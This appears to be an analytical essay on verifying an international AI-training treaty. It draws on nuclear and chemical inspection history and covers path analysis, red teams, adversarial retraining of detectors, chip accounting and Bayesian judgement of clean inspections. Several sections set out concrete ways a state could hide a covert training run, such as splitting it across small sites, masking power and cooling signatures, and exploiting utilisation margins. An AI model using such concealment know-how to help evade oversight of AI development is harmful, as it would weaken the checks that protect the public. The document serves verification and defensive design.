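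The cavities were the only method that scientists on the monitoring side found before anyone was known to have used it. Negotiators were therefore warned before they signed, which is the aim of path analysis, or working out in advance how a state could hide each step of a violation. But the warning relied on a decoupling factor about four times the one later measured in the Sterling test, and it strengthened the case against a ban that would have stopped most large underground tests. If inspectors of an AI agreement discover a way to hide a data centre, they should measure how well it works before negotiators decide what to give up because of it.

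More accurate measurements of reactor fuel would not have exposed Iraq's calutrons, because inspectors could not look where the calutrons were. An AI agreement could have the same problem if inspectors had an excellent classifier for jobs at declared data centres but no right to enter other buildings.

The legal ban on chemical weapons was broad enough that Russia could not claim Novichok, a new agent, fell outside it, and states could condemn its use without first renegotiating the ban. But the ban did not help anyone find the agent. Likewise, a ban on AI training runs above a certain size would cover every way of hiding one, but inspectors would still need a signal that the hidden run gives off and a procedure for changing their methods when they learn of a new way to hide runs.

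An Iraqi defector and a Russian chemist exposed both programmes that states really hid, which routine inspections had missed. Gsponer's warning about Iraq turned out to be right and Romney's alarming earthquake figures turned out to be wrong, but officials at the time would have had trouble telling which to believe.

These cases show that each kind of gap is possible, but not how common such gaps are. They are well known because the concealment surprised people. A fair sample would also include cheating that inspectors caught routinely, plans governments dropped because they expected to be caught, and programmes nobody has found. The first two would make inspection look better than it does here, and the third would make it look worse. The delays of 6 to 43 years are also not a reliable guide to the typical delay, because a gap that inspectors closed within months would probably not have become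 famous.

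## Listing concealment methods before a state uses them

Albert Latter worked out that a cavity could muffle a nuclear test before any government was known to have tried it. An inspectorate can search for such methods deliberately by mapping the routes to a violation, having a team play the evader, and using a computer to generate examples that are hard for its detectors to catch.

### How the IAEA maps routes to a bomb

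Path analysis breaks a violation into the steps it needs and asks how inspectors could see each one. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the example of a state that has declared a research reactor and a plant that converts uranium from one chemical form to another. To get plutonium, the state could:

1. Divert uranium from the declared plant.
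2. Make the uranium into targets for the reactor at a secret site.
3. Put the targets in the declared reactor, where some of the uranium turns into plutonium.
4. Separate the plutonium from the targets in secret.

The agency sets a "technical objective" for each step, meaning something inspectors should be able to detect. The state needs all four steps, so inspectors can expose the plan by detecting any one of them. The agency analyses every technically plausible path without judging whether the state wants a bomb, so it can apply the method to any country without accusing anyone.

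The agency can't watch every step equally closely. It prioritizes steps that the state is technically able to take, that involve material close to weapons grade, that inspectors can detect effectively, or that many paths share. Where possible, it plans more than one way to meet each objective.

The IAEA first used path analysis in the 1980s, but gave inspectors only the resulting list of activities. By its own account, inspectors then concentrated on completing the list instead of detecting what the activities were meant to detect. If an AI agreement listed measurements without their purpose, inspectors might similarly keep taking a measurement after it had stopped revealing anything.

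Analysts can draw the paths as a network of facilities joined by arrows. *Acquisition Pathway Analysis* (2019), a set of slides on the method, sorts the steps into four types: diverting declared material, misusing a declared facility, producing material in a secret facility, and importing material without declaring it. The analysis still depends heavily on expert judgement, and estimates of how long a path would take are uncertain and open to bias. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) presents software to support the analysis.

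### The method applied to a secret training run

The four types of step apply easily to AI. A state could remove chips from a declared data centre, run a forbidden job in one, build a secret data centre, or acquire chips without declaring them. Koopmanschap and Barten used a similar scheme to compare eight proposals for AI agreements. The proposals focused more on monitoring declared facilities than on finding hidden ones or controlling new chips. Analysts can find such gaps without inspecting anything.

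The table lists six things a covert run needs. The last column gives one relevant measure for each, with Scher and Thiergart's rating of its feasibility and their estimate of how long it would take to develop and introduce.

| Need | What inspectors could observe | General class of concealment | Measure and rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production, sales and site counts | Diversion and false records | Register of owners and locations: high, under 1 year |
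| Buildings | Construction and unusual layouts | Disguise as another kind of site, or burial | Satellite photographs: high, under 1 year |
| Power | Large, steady demand | Blending in with other users, or private generation | Telling training from other use by power draw: medium, under 1 year |
| Cooling | Heat and outdoor equipment | Smaller sites, or sites with another reason for cooling | Infrared satellite images: high, under 1 year |
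| Staff | Movements and jobs of specialists | Cover jobs and secrecy | Tracking of key specialists: high, under 1 year |
| Network links | Heavy traffic between chips | Splitting the job, or imitating permitted work | Limits on links between groups of chips: high, 1–2 years |

A "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. "Low" means that a measure is politically intractable or technically very difficult. The ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them.

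A high rating doesn't mean a measure would catch a state that is trying to hide. Satellite photographs get a high rating because satellites already exist, but Scher and Thiergart also think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it had the chips. Inspectors could soon measure power draw, but a state might make training look like ordinary use at about 20% higher cost. Inspectors therefore need a second rating of how well each measure works against someone who knows about it. Koopmanschap and Barten make a start by rating methods of finding hidden sites both with and without active concealment.

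Some rows are also weaker for smaller sites. Cooling towers look out of place on a 10-megawatt site because only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger ones. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 1,000 H100s can instead use the kind of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets.

The power needed for a given amount of computing also falls over time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same computing would need only about 32 megawatts (130 ÷ 1.6³) three years later, so an analysis done when a treaty is signed would soon be out of date.

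A state with three ways to get chips, four ways to house them and two ways to power them has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 paths. Analysts can study the nine options one at a time, but they also have to look for choices that affect several rows of the table at once. For instance, a state could divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites, each drawing about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a state could tolerate the loss of efficiency, which might be 30%. Dividing the chips would make the buildings, power use and cooling all harder to spot. It would not reduce the number of chips, though, and Baker and colleagues expect that whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still expose the project.

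Baker and colleagues also suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of comparing a facility with its design documents, so that inspectors can check a declared data centre for hidden rooms.

Analysts can also examine a single concealment method in much more depth. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that a large training run would be much harder to hide on the seabed than at a disguised or underground site on land, mainly because of maintenance. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and many common repairs need a person on site. Inspectors could look for such a site by watching a small number of ships, since only about 60 in the world can lay submarine cables and few of those can lay the power cables it would need.

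### A team that plays the evader

The designers of an inspection system are poorly placed to find its gaps, because a gap is usually something they didn't think of. Computer security firms deal with this by hiring a red team, which the US standards agency NIST defines as a group with permission to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems (reported by WTOP, 2026).

For an AI agreement, the team would need people who have built data centres, run large training jobs, traded chips and managed electricity grids, along with customs investigators and former intelligence officers who know how governments keep large projects secret. Most of them should have had no part in designing the inspection methods.

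The team should know everything a party to the treaty would know, including what inspectors measure, how often, and at what threshold a detector raises an alarm. It should also have a working copy of each detector. If the organisers hold back some of this, a failed attempt may show only that the team lacked information a real evader would have.

A team searching for concealment methods can't match a real evader's resources. Scher and Thiergart cite a definition of the most capable attackers based on about 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. If a team of 20 finds a gap in three months, a government could find it too, but if the team finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that no gap exists.

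The organisers could then stage some of the team's ideas and mix them with ordinary cases, without telling the inspectors which are which. Even a perfect result would leave a lot of doubt. Inspectors with a true detection rate of 74% would still catch all of ten staged violations about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Catching all ten would therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is at least about 74%, and only for the kinds of concealment that the team tried.

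There is little published evidence that such exercises find real gaps in treaty inspection. Governments and researchers have staged many mock inspections, but the host team usually plays a cooperative country. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a mock inspection in which one group played a country dismantling its warheads and another played the monitors. The two groups soon clashed over equipment checks. The monitors hadn't expected to justify their checks, while the hosts expected an equal part in them, partly because a mistake could make an honest country look guilty.

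The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* describes a similar exercise, NuDiVe. The leader of its inspection team said working with real equipment revealed problems nobody foresaw, such as managing time. In October 1998, American and Russian experts met in Snezhinsk, a Russian nuclear weapons centre, to rehearse an inspection under the nuclear test ban. One of their aims was to find ambiguous wording in the treaty.

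These exercises are good evidence that rehearsals reveal practical problems that documents don't. None of them tested whether a determined evader could get past the inspectors. Any government that has run such a test on its own monitoring methods has good reason to keep the results secret, so the lack of published examples doesn't mean that red teams fail. But an inspectorate that sets up a red team has no public record of success to cite.

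### Letting the detector look for its own mistakes

Researchers have much better measurements for an automated evader. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe PROBE, a method that uses a detector of synthetic images to steer an image generator towards pictures that the detector misclassifies. They argue that a generator can produce a far wider range of images than it does with ordinary prompts and settings, so a detector trained on its usual output has been trained on only a narrow part of that range.

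PROBE leaves the generator's original settings alone and trains a small set of extra ones to make this quantity as low as possible, averaged over many images:

loss = −ln(1 − p) + λ × change in appearance

Here p is the probability the detector gives that an image is synthetic. The first part is 3.0 when the detector is 95% sure and 0.1 when it is 10% sure, so training favours images that fool the detector. The second part, weighted by λ, compares each image with the one the unmodified generator would have made from the same prompt and starting noise. This stops the generator from fooling the detector with distorted pictures. The researchers then label the new images as synthetic and retrain the detector on them, along with real and ordinary synthetic images.

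They tested the retrained detectors on seven image collections and measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on real images and accuracy on synthetic ones. This score rose from 63.5% to 78.1% for a detector built on ResNet-50, an older type of image network, and from 87.4% to 93.9% for one built on the foundation model DINOv2.

The gain didn't come just from having more images. For five of the collections, Cao and colleagues compared several ways of adding training images to the ResNet-50 detector:

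| Added training images | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.9% |
| More ordinary images from the same generator | 67.5% |
| Images with pixels altered to fool the detector | 70.6% |
| Images altered during generation to fool the detector | 70.2% |
| PROBE images | 76.0% |

The improvement also carried over to other types of generator. PROBE used a diffusion model, but the DINOv2 detector's average on six GANs and one autoregressive model rose from 83.7% to 93.8%. This is encouraging for inspectors because it suggests that looking for a detector's mistakes on one known technique can prepare it for some techniques it has not seen.

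It didn't prepare the detectors for every generator. On images from the generator FLUX, the DINOv2 detector improved from 49.3% to only 66.8%, although it scored at least 97.5% on the other five generators in the same collection. A rival detector, DDA, scored 78.1% on FLUX. The ResNet-50 detector stayed close to chance on BigGAN, DALL-E 2 and Firefly.

The tests also used images whose makers were not trying to fool the retrained detector. A state with a copy of that detector could run the same kind of search against it. Cao and colleagues repeated the whole process, and the second and third rounds added only 1.3 and 0.7 percentage points to the average. But those gains measure how well the detector recognised images from other generators, not how hard it had become to fool.

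### Making fakes from real photographs

PROBE needs a generator to start from. In 2022, Kaede Shiohara and Toshihiko Yamasaki proposed a method for detecting face swaps that doesn't need one. Their "self-blended images" start with a single real photograph. A program makes two slightly different copies, for example by changing the colours or sharpness of one, and then blends the face from one copy into the other. The result shows the same person but has small mismatches around the face, like those a face-swapping program leaves.

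The detector never trains on the output of a particular face-swapping program, so it is less likely to memorise one program's quirks. It learns to recognise the trace that any program leaves when it pastes one face into another picture. But the method assumes such pasting. A video generator that creates the whole scene need not leave a join around the face, and most of the detectors in Shykula and colleagues' test did badly on such videos.

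Self-blended images may be a more useful model than PROBE for treaty inspectors, who have no known violations but plenty of normal data. Inspectors could take a year of power readings from an ordinary site, add the load that a hidden cluster would need, and train a detector to tell the altered record from the original. To use something like PROBE, they would first need a simulator that produces realistic records of secret sites and ensures that every simulated site has enough chips, electricity and cooling. An image generator produces actual examples of synthetic images, but a simulated data centre depends on its designer's assumptions. A detector could learn to spot flaws in the simulation and still miss a real site.

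### Shared assumptions and published lists

A search can miss a method because everyone involved thinks alike. PROBE is a small example. Cao and colleagues used three detectors to guide the generator, and the resulting images mostly overlapped. Combining these images raised average accuracy on the five collections by only 0.7 points over images made with one detector. Using three generators instead of one, with the same number of images, raised the average over all seven collections by 2.1 points, from 78.1% to 80.2%.

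These comparisons are small and concern images, but they suggest that an inspectorate may gain more from varied starting points than from more critics. It could ask one team to begin with a site that looks like a factory, another with a military base and a third with a project divided among universities. Teams from different countries could also work separately, then compare their lists. Nearly identical lists may mean that the teams have found most of the methods, or just that they share training and assumptions.

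A complete list would also help a government planning to cheat. The IAEA describes its plan for each country in an internal document, and its report explaining path analysis was marked for official use only. Secrecy also has drawbacks, and it helped keep the Novichok agents off the list of controlled chemicals for years.

Inspectors could publish the general classes of concealment and their countermeasures, but restrict detailed results about methods they can't yet detect. A well-funded state would think of the obvious methods anyway, and would learn most from a list that ranked the unusual ones by how often they evade inspectors. The underwater study does little harm by this standard, because it concludes that the method is unattractive and identifies the stages at which a state would probably be caught.

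An international inspectorate would struggle to keep such a ranking secret, since some of its staff may come from the countries it inspects. Its planners should assume that the ranking will leak and ask whether the inspections would still work.

### AI on both sides of the search

Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that verification methods designed for current opponents might not withstand much more capable AI. A major state operation might then have something like 100,000 AI systems at or above the level of human experts, instead of 1,000 people. AI agents in late 2026 can already work on long technical problems in large teams. An inspectorate could have them read the treaty, propose thousands of ways to evade it and check a state's records for contradictions, but a government could also use them to search the treaty for gaps.

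It may seem that equal help for both sides would cancel out, but a simple model suggests otherwise. Suppose there are 100 workable hiding methods, and each side has the same chance p of finding any one of them, independently of the other. The expected number that only the evader finds is:

100 × p × (1 − p)

This leaves 16 methods that the evader finds and inspectors miss if each side finds 20% of all methods, 25 if each finds 50%, and 9 if each finds 90%. If both sides get better at searching, inspectors are worse off at first and benefit only once they can find most of the methods. The model probably overstates the number of missed methods, because a method that is easy for one side to find is usually easy for the other. The two sides' lists would overlap even more if they used similar AI systems, but an evader needs only one method that works.

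Finding a concealment method is also easier than carrying it out. The state still has to get the chips, build the site and keep its staff quiet, and AI that is good at finding ideas helps less with these tasks. Inspectors also have to act on their ideas, and discovering a gap after the treaty is signed helps little if they can't change their methods.

Access to AI could become unequal too. If a treaty limited the training of new models and one state broke it without being caught, that state might have a better model than the inspectors and could use it to plan how to hide its next training run.

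## Choosing signals and judging a clean inspection

No list of hiding methods is complete, so inspectors need signals that remain when the method changes. A method signal, such as a particular type of cooling tower, comes from one way of carrying out a violation, while an activity signal comes from the violation itself. For example, any large training run needs chips, draws power and turns almost all of that power into heat, whatever the building looks like. A state can often remove a method signal easily, but its only options with an activity signal are to mask it, blend it with something else, or do less of the forbidden work.

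### Chips, power and heat

Baker and colleagues compare the resources that AI development needs by how specialised they are and how much physical space they take up. Leading AI chips are both highly specialised and bulky. Electricity supplies are just as bulky but have many other uses, while datasets and algorithms take up almost no space.

Power use can be an ambiguous activity signal. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and a site of that size also resembles millions of ordinary commercial customers. A load that stays level day and night is more distinctive, but cryptocurrency mines, large refrigerated buildings and some factories also have level loads.

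Classifiers that combine power use with network and chip measurements have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Nobody has systematically tested them on disguised training. Ansari also found no published false positive rate for detecting training from power use alone.

Activity signals shrink when a violation takes less computing:

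chips needed = total operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds available)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, about 1,000 H100s would need a month to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. They would draw roughly 1 megawatt, whereas Clymer's satellite classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts. The 16 chips that the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities would need about five years to reach the limit.

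More efficient training makes the problem worse. Suppose that each year, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given capability and new chips did 1.6 times as much computing per watt. After three years, the power needed would have fallen by a factor of (2 × 1.6)³ ≈ 33, and a 10-megawatt project would need about 0.3 megawatts.

The draft treaty restricts research partly for this reason, but research leaves even weaker signals. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The paper describes clusters of that size as effectively undetectable.

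### Training spread over many sites

A state can also split a training run across several sites. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training distributed over several clusters from decentralised training, in which many members of a community contribute computing power. They expect both to make training harder to detect and shut down, but think export controls on chips will remain useful.

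Distance between sites used to be a serious obstacle because chips exchange huge amounts of data during training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. This cuts traffic about 500-fold but makes training less efficient. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing power.

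A project that would need 10,000 H100s at a single site would therefore need about 15,000 across eight sites, or about 1,900 at each. Each site would draw about 2 megawatts instead of 10, too little for satellites to find reliably. But the state would have to get 5,000 more chips without anyone noticing.

Networks that train AI models over the public internet are still small. By December 2025, their largest runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth as many as the largest conventional runs. Epoch AI estimated that they were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for conventional training, but doubted that they could gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

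That is less reassuring for a treaty, because its limit may be far below the largest training runs. The biggest of these projects was already within a factor of two of the draft treaty's ban, and at 20-fold annual growth it would reach it in about two months. Inspectors could easily find public networks, which recruit openly, but a government would be more likely to link its own hidden sites. Companies may eventually link distant sites for ordinary reasons too, so heavy traffic between data centres would not by itself be suspicious. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, for example, outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites.

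### Making a state account for its chips

Instead of hunting for violations, inspectors can require a state to declare its chips and show what it used them for. Baker and colleagues divide this task into four questions:

1. Did the state do the work it declared, in the way it described?
2. Does that work comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared chips also do something else?
4. Does the state have chips that it never declared?

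An inventory is the simplest place to start. Suppose a state declares a million chips but has secretly moved 10,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random from the inventory, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the state has moved only 1,000 chips, the chance falls to 26%, although 1,000 chips are enough to reach the draft treaty's limit in a month. Random checks also cannot find chips that were never in the inventory. Public research has linked about 78% of leading AI chips to an owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has traced only 15% to specific buildings.

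Inspectors can check declared work by recomputing samples of it. The state keeps records of a training run, the inspectors choose random segments, and a computer that both sides trust repeats them. If 5% of the segments are false, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so an honest result may match only approximately. Inspectors therefore have to allow small differences, which a cheat could exploit. A state might also fabricate records that pass the check without having done the work. Baker and colleagues list tests for such fabrications among the unsolved research problems.

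Recomputation does not show whether the chips had time for other work. For that, inspectors compare the time available with the time the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Suppose a state runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares a job of 10²⁵ operations, permitted under a treaty with a higher limit than the draft's. At 40% utilisation, the job would take 6.9 million chip-hours and so would account for nearly all of the total. But if the state's engineers secretly achieved 50%, the job took only 5.6 million. The other 1.6 million would be enough for a hidden run of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the draft treaty's limit.

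Inspectors could assume 50% efficiency from the start, but then an honest state that reached only 40% could not explain 23% of its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such states become more efficient, or measuring the chips' power use in more detail to see whether it fits the declared job.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would record hashes of all this traffic (short codes that change if the data change). The state would later have to show that its declared work matches the recorded hashes. This could expose undeclared work inside a known data centre, but the proposal explicitly leaves out undeclared chips elsewhere.

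### Signed origin records for images

People can also judge whether a photograph is real by checking a record of its origin instead of looking for signs of a fake. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for such records. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed an image, then signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the image or the record since. The check does not depend on recognising a generator, so it works equally well however realistic generated images become.

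A missing provenance record is weak evidence that a photograph is fake, because most genuine photographs have none and taking a screenshot removes any that existed. A valid signature shows only who signed the record, not whether its contents are true. A dishonest signer can attach a false history, and someone can photograph a synthetic image on a screen with a camera that signs its photos.

An unsigned image is like an undeclared data centre, and a dishonest signer is like a state that files false declarations. But a treaty has an advantage over the C2PA standard, under which signing is voluntary, because it can make declarations compulsory. A large undeclared cluster would then itself be a violation, so inspectors who found one would not have to prove what its chips had been doing.

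### The six layers

Baker and colleagues consider their six verification layers largely independent and think a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it could catch | Stated weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Work that differs from records the chips have signed | Security flaws and untrusted suppliers; existing chips may need replacing |
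| Network taps | Data passing between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware; encryption can hide the data |
| Sensors for power and similar measurements, with recomputation | Chip time or power use that declared work cannot explain | Imprecise, so small violations can fit within the error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that a willing employee knows about | A state may use a small, loyal team |
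| Interviews | Employees' contradictory accounts | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Any violation, without the state's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The features inside chips would give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but their security record is poor. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024 alone. Some flaws cannot be fixed after the chip is made, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. The UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions to run confidential safety tests in a pilot project with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The project shows that the features can be useful between partners, but it did not test them against a government trying to break them.

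Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security and add them to existing chips. Precise coverage would require millions of them, though, and they work only where inspectors know there are chips. To cover hidden sites, both layers rely on tracking chips from the factory onwards, or on sealed servers that block forbidden work.

The three layers that depend on people are closer to being ready. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, inspectors would have a 95% chance of hearing from at least one. With 30 people, the chance would be only 26%, and Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs. The chances also aren't really independent, because fear of punishment can silence a whole team. Inspectors could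 protect informants by interviewing many employees for the same length of time, so that an employer couldn't tell who had reported something.

In 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. A mechanism that counts operations inside the chip, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough. Ansari recommends aiming for devices that reveal tampering instead of devices that nobody can tamper with. Inspectors would then have to visit regularly to check for signs of it. The IAEA protects its own equipment this way.

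Strong layers for declared sites also do little good if the state can use a hidden one. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations and 90% of undeclared jobs at known sites, but only 40% of hidden sites, a state that knows this will build a hidden site and face a 40% chance of being caught. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as violations need less computing. They still don't recommend putting all the research effort there, because progress may be easier on tracking new chips and monitoring known sites.

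### When one technique defeats every layer

Adding layers helps a great deal if they fail independently. If each of three layers misses 30% of violations, the chance that all three miss the same one is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

A new technique may defeat all of them at once, however. If there is a 20% chance that the state has such a technique, and the layers otherwise fail independently, the chance of missing the violation is:

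0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027 ≈ 22%

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared weakness. Doubling the number of layers to six would reduce the total risk only from 22% to 20%, while halving the chance of a shared failure, from 20% to 10%, would reduce it to about 12%.

Inspectors should therefore combine signals that are hard to evade with the same preparations. An underground site with its own power station could escape both satellite photographs and checks of electricity bills, so inspectors who already have the photographs would gain more from chip records or informants than from checking the bills.

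Layers can also strengthen one another. Baker and colleagues point out that a state would need specialists to break the security features in its chips, and each specialist is another person who might talk. Assuming that the layers fail independently then underestimates the chance of detection, because defeating one layer makes another more likely to work.

Adding layers also increases false alarms. If three independent layers each wrongly flag 1% of compliant sites, and any alarm triggers an investigation, inspectors will investigate about 3% of those sites.

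### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that another state is violating the agreement. The inspectors detect 90% of violations that use known techniques and 20% of those that use unseen ones. They visit and find nothing. How likely should the government now think a violation is?

The answer depends on u, the share of violators who use an unseen technique. The chance m that inspectors miss a violation is:

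m = (1 − u) × 0.1 + u × 0.8

Let p be the chance of a violation before the inspection. Assuming that a compliant state always passes, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a violation after a clean result:

p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 such inspections take place in states that are violating the agreement. If 30% of violators use an unseen technique, inspectors miss 7 of the 70 violations that use known techniques and 24 of the 30 that use unseen ones. The 900 inspections of compliant states also produce clean results, so 31 of the 931 clean results, or about 3%, come from violators.

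| Violators using an unseen technique | Violations missed | Chance of a violation after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 31% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 73% | 7.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 8.2% |

The same clean inspection can therefore lower the government's estimate from 10% to 1%, or barely change it. False alarms make little difference here. If inspectors wrongly flagged 5% of compliant states, the 3.3% would rise to 3.5%.

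Inspectors can estimate the 90% by staging violations and get a rough idea of the 20% by testing detectors on techniques kept out of the training data. The starting 10% is a political judgement of a kind governments make regularly. Nobody can measure u, which depends on what a particular government will decide after studying the inspection methods. Past cases are a poor guide because a high detection rate for known techniques gives a determined violator a reason to find a new one. A cautious government should look at the lower rows of the table.

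Those rows also show that when most violators use an unseen technique, money is better spent on detecting unseen techniques than known ones. If 90% of violators use an unseen technique, raising the detection rate for known techniques from 90% to 99% lowers the chance of a violation after a clean inspection only from 7.5% to 7.4%. Raising the rate for unseen techniques from 20% to 50% lowers it to 4.9%.

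Repeating an inspection with the same methods lowers the chance of a violation only so far. Take the case in which 30% of violators use an unseen technique, and suppose that an unseen technique that escapes the first inspection also escapes later ones. If each visit is an independent chance to catch violators who use known techniques, repeated visits will eventually catch nearly all of them. But the chance of a violation never falls below about 2.6%, even after a hundred clean reports. An inspection that uses a different kind of evidence could lower it further.

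### Surprise visits and undisclosed methods

Inspectors can make evasion harder by visiting sites unpredictably, so that the state can't clean up before a scheduled date. If they visit a random 10 of 100 declared sites each month, a violation at one site has a 27% chance of coinciding with a visit if it lasts three months, and a 72% chance if it lasts a year. But inspectors who arrive during a violation still have to recognise it.

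Inspectors could also vary what they measure. A treaty might approve ten methods and let inspectors choose three at random for each visit. The state would have to prepare for all ten, even though the inspectors would use only three. But a technique that only one of the ten methods can detect would have a 70% chance of escaping any one visit.

Keeping some methods secret offers more protection, since a state can't design its concealment around a measurement it doesn't know about. But governments must agree to what inspectors do on their soil, and few would accept an unexplained device in a data centre on trust, because it could steal an AI model or sabotage the chips. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet every device and take a random sample apart. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in a method. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the methods for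 outside testing and keeping others confidential.

A partial solution is to keep secret detection methods outside the other state's territory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use its own satellites and other "national technical means" and prohibited interference with them. Neither side had to reveal everything its satellites could detect.

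The parties could also agree on the measurements but not on how inspectors analyse them. The state would supply its records to a secure computer, where inspectors would run tests the state had not seen. If the computer could release only "pass" or "fail", the state could accept these tests with little fear of losing its secrets. But a "fail" from a secret test would be hard to use as public evidence, so inspectors would probably need to follow it with an open inspection.

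States can also agree in advance to surprise inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever done so. Frequent random visits might work better for an AI agreement because they accuse nobody. A government that has to name a suspect before inspectors can go may decide that the accusation would do too much diplomatic harm.

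## Updating methods and re-examining stored evidence

Even with surprise visits and undisclosed methods, a state may find a technique that the detector misses and keep using it until inspectors update the detector. This exposure period is the time it takes inspectors to obtain a first known example, label it, retrain the detector, and deploy the new version.

All four together take less than a month for most ordinary malware. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which defenders detected 66% of malware within 24 hours, 72% within a week and 93% within a month.

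The slowest part determines most of the total. If the four parts take 300, 60, 2 and 180 days, the exposure period is 542 days. Cutting retraining from two days to one hour would shorten it by less than half a percent.

### Retraining takes seconds or days

Fontana and colleagues measured how long it takes to update small deepfake detectors. Retraining on all the data took 15 to 75 hours on one graphics card, depending on the model. Updating a detector with only a sample of each month's new images took at most 14 seconds.

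Quick updates can make a detector worse at detecting older fakes. When the researchers simply trained one model on each month's sample, its final AUROC over all six datasets was 0.59. A training method that also replayed stored examples and protected the settings that mattered for older fakes scored 0.85, close to the 0.87 from full retraining. An inspectorate would need to test every update on old concealment methods as well as new ones, because a state could go back to one that the detector no longer detected.

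### Waiting for labels

Labels take much longer. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) explains that suspicious files queue for sandboxes, the isolated computers in which analysts run them, and that human analysts are even scarcer. Antivirus products also revise their verdicts, and according to Pendlebury and colleagues, verdicts on VirusTotal settle only after about a year.

Miller and colleagues measured the effect of this delay by retraining a Windows malware detector every week on files spanning two and a half years, 1.1 million in total. The detector caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5% when trained on the labels available at the time, but appeared to catch 91% when trained on labels collected months later. Many studies train on such later labels, so they report results that no one could have achieved at the time.

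Expert reviewers can make up much of the difference. The detector caught 77% of malware with ten reviews a day and 89% with 80. Miller and colleagues simulated the reviewers using scans made at least eight months after each file appeared. When they made the reviewers recognise only 90% of malware and wrongly flag 5% of harmless files, the detector still caught 82% of malware.

Pendlebury and colleagues compared the effort required by several strategies over four years of Android apps. In active learning, people label the apps that the detector classified with the least confidence each month, and the detector is then retrained on them.

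| Strategy | Apps labelled | Drebin's average F1 | DeepDrebin's average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Active learning, 1% of apps | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Active learning, 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Active learning, 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Retraining on every app | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Setting uncertain apps aside | 0 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

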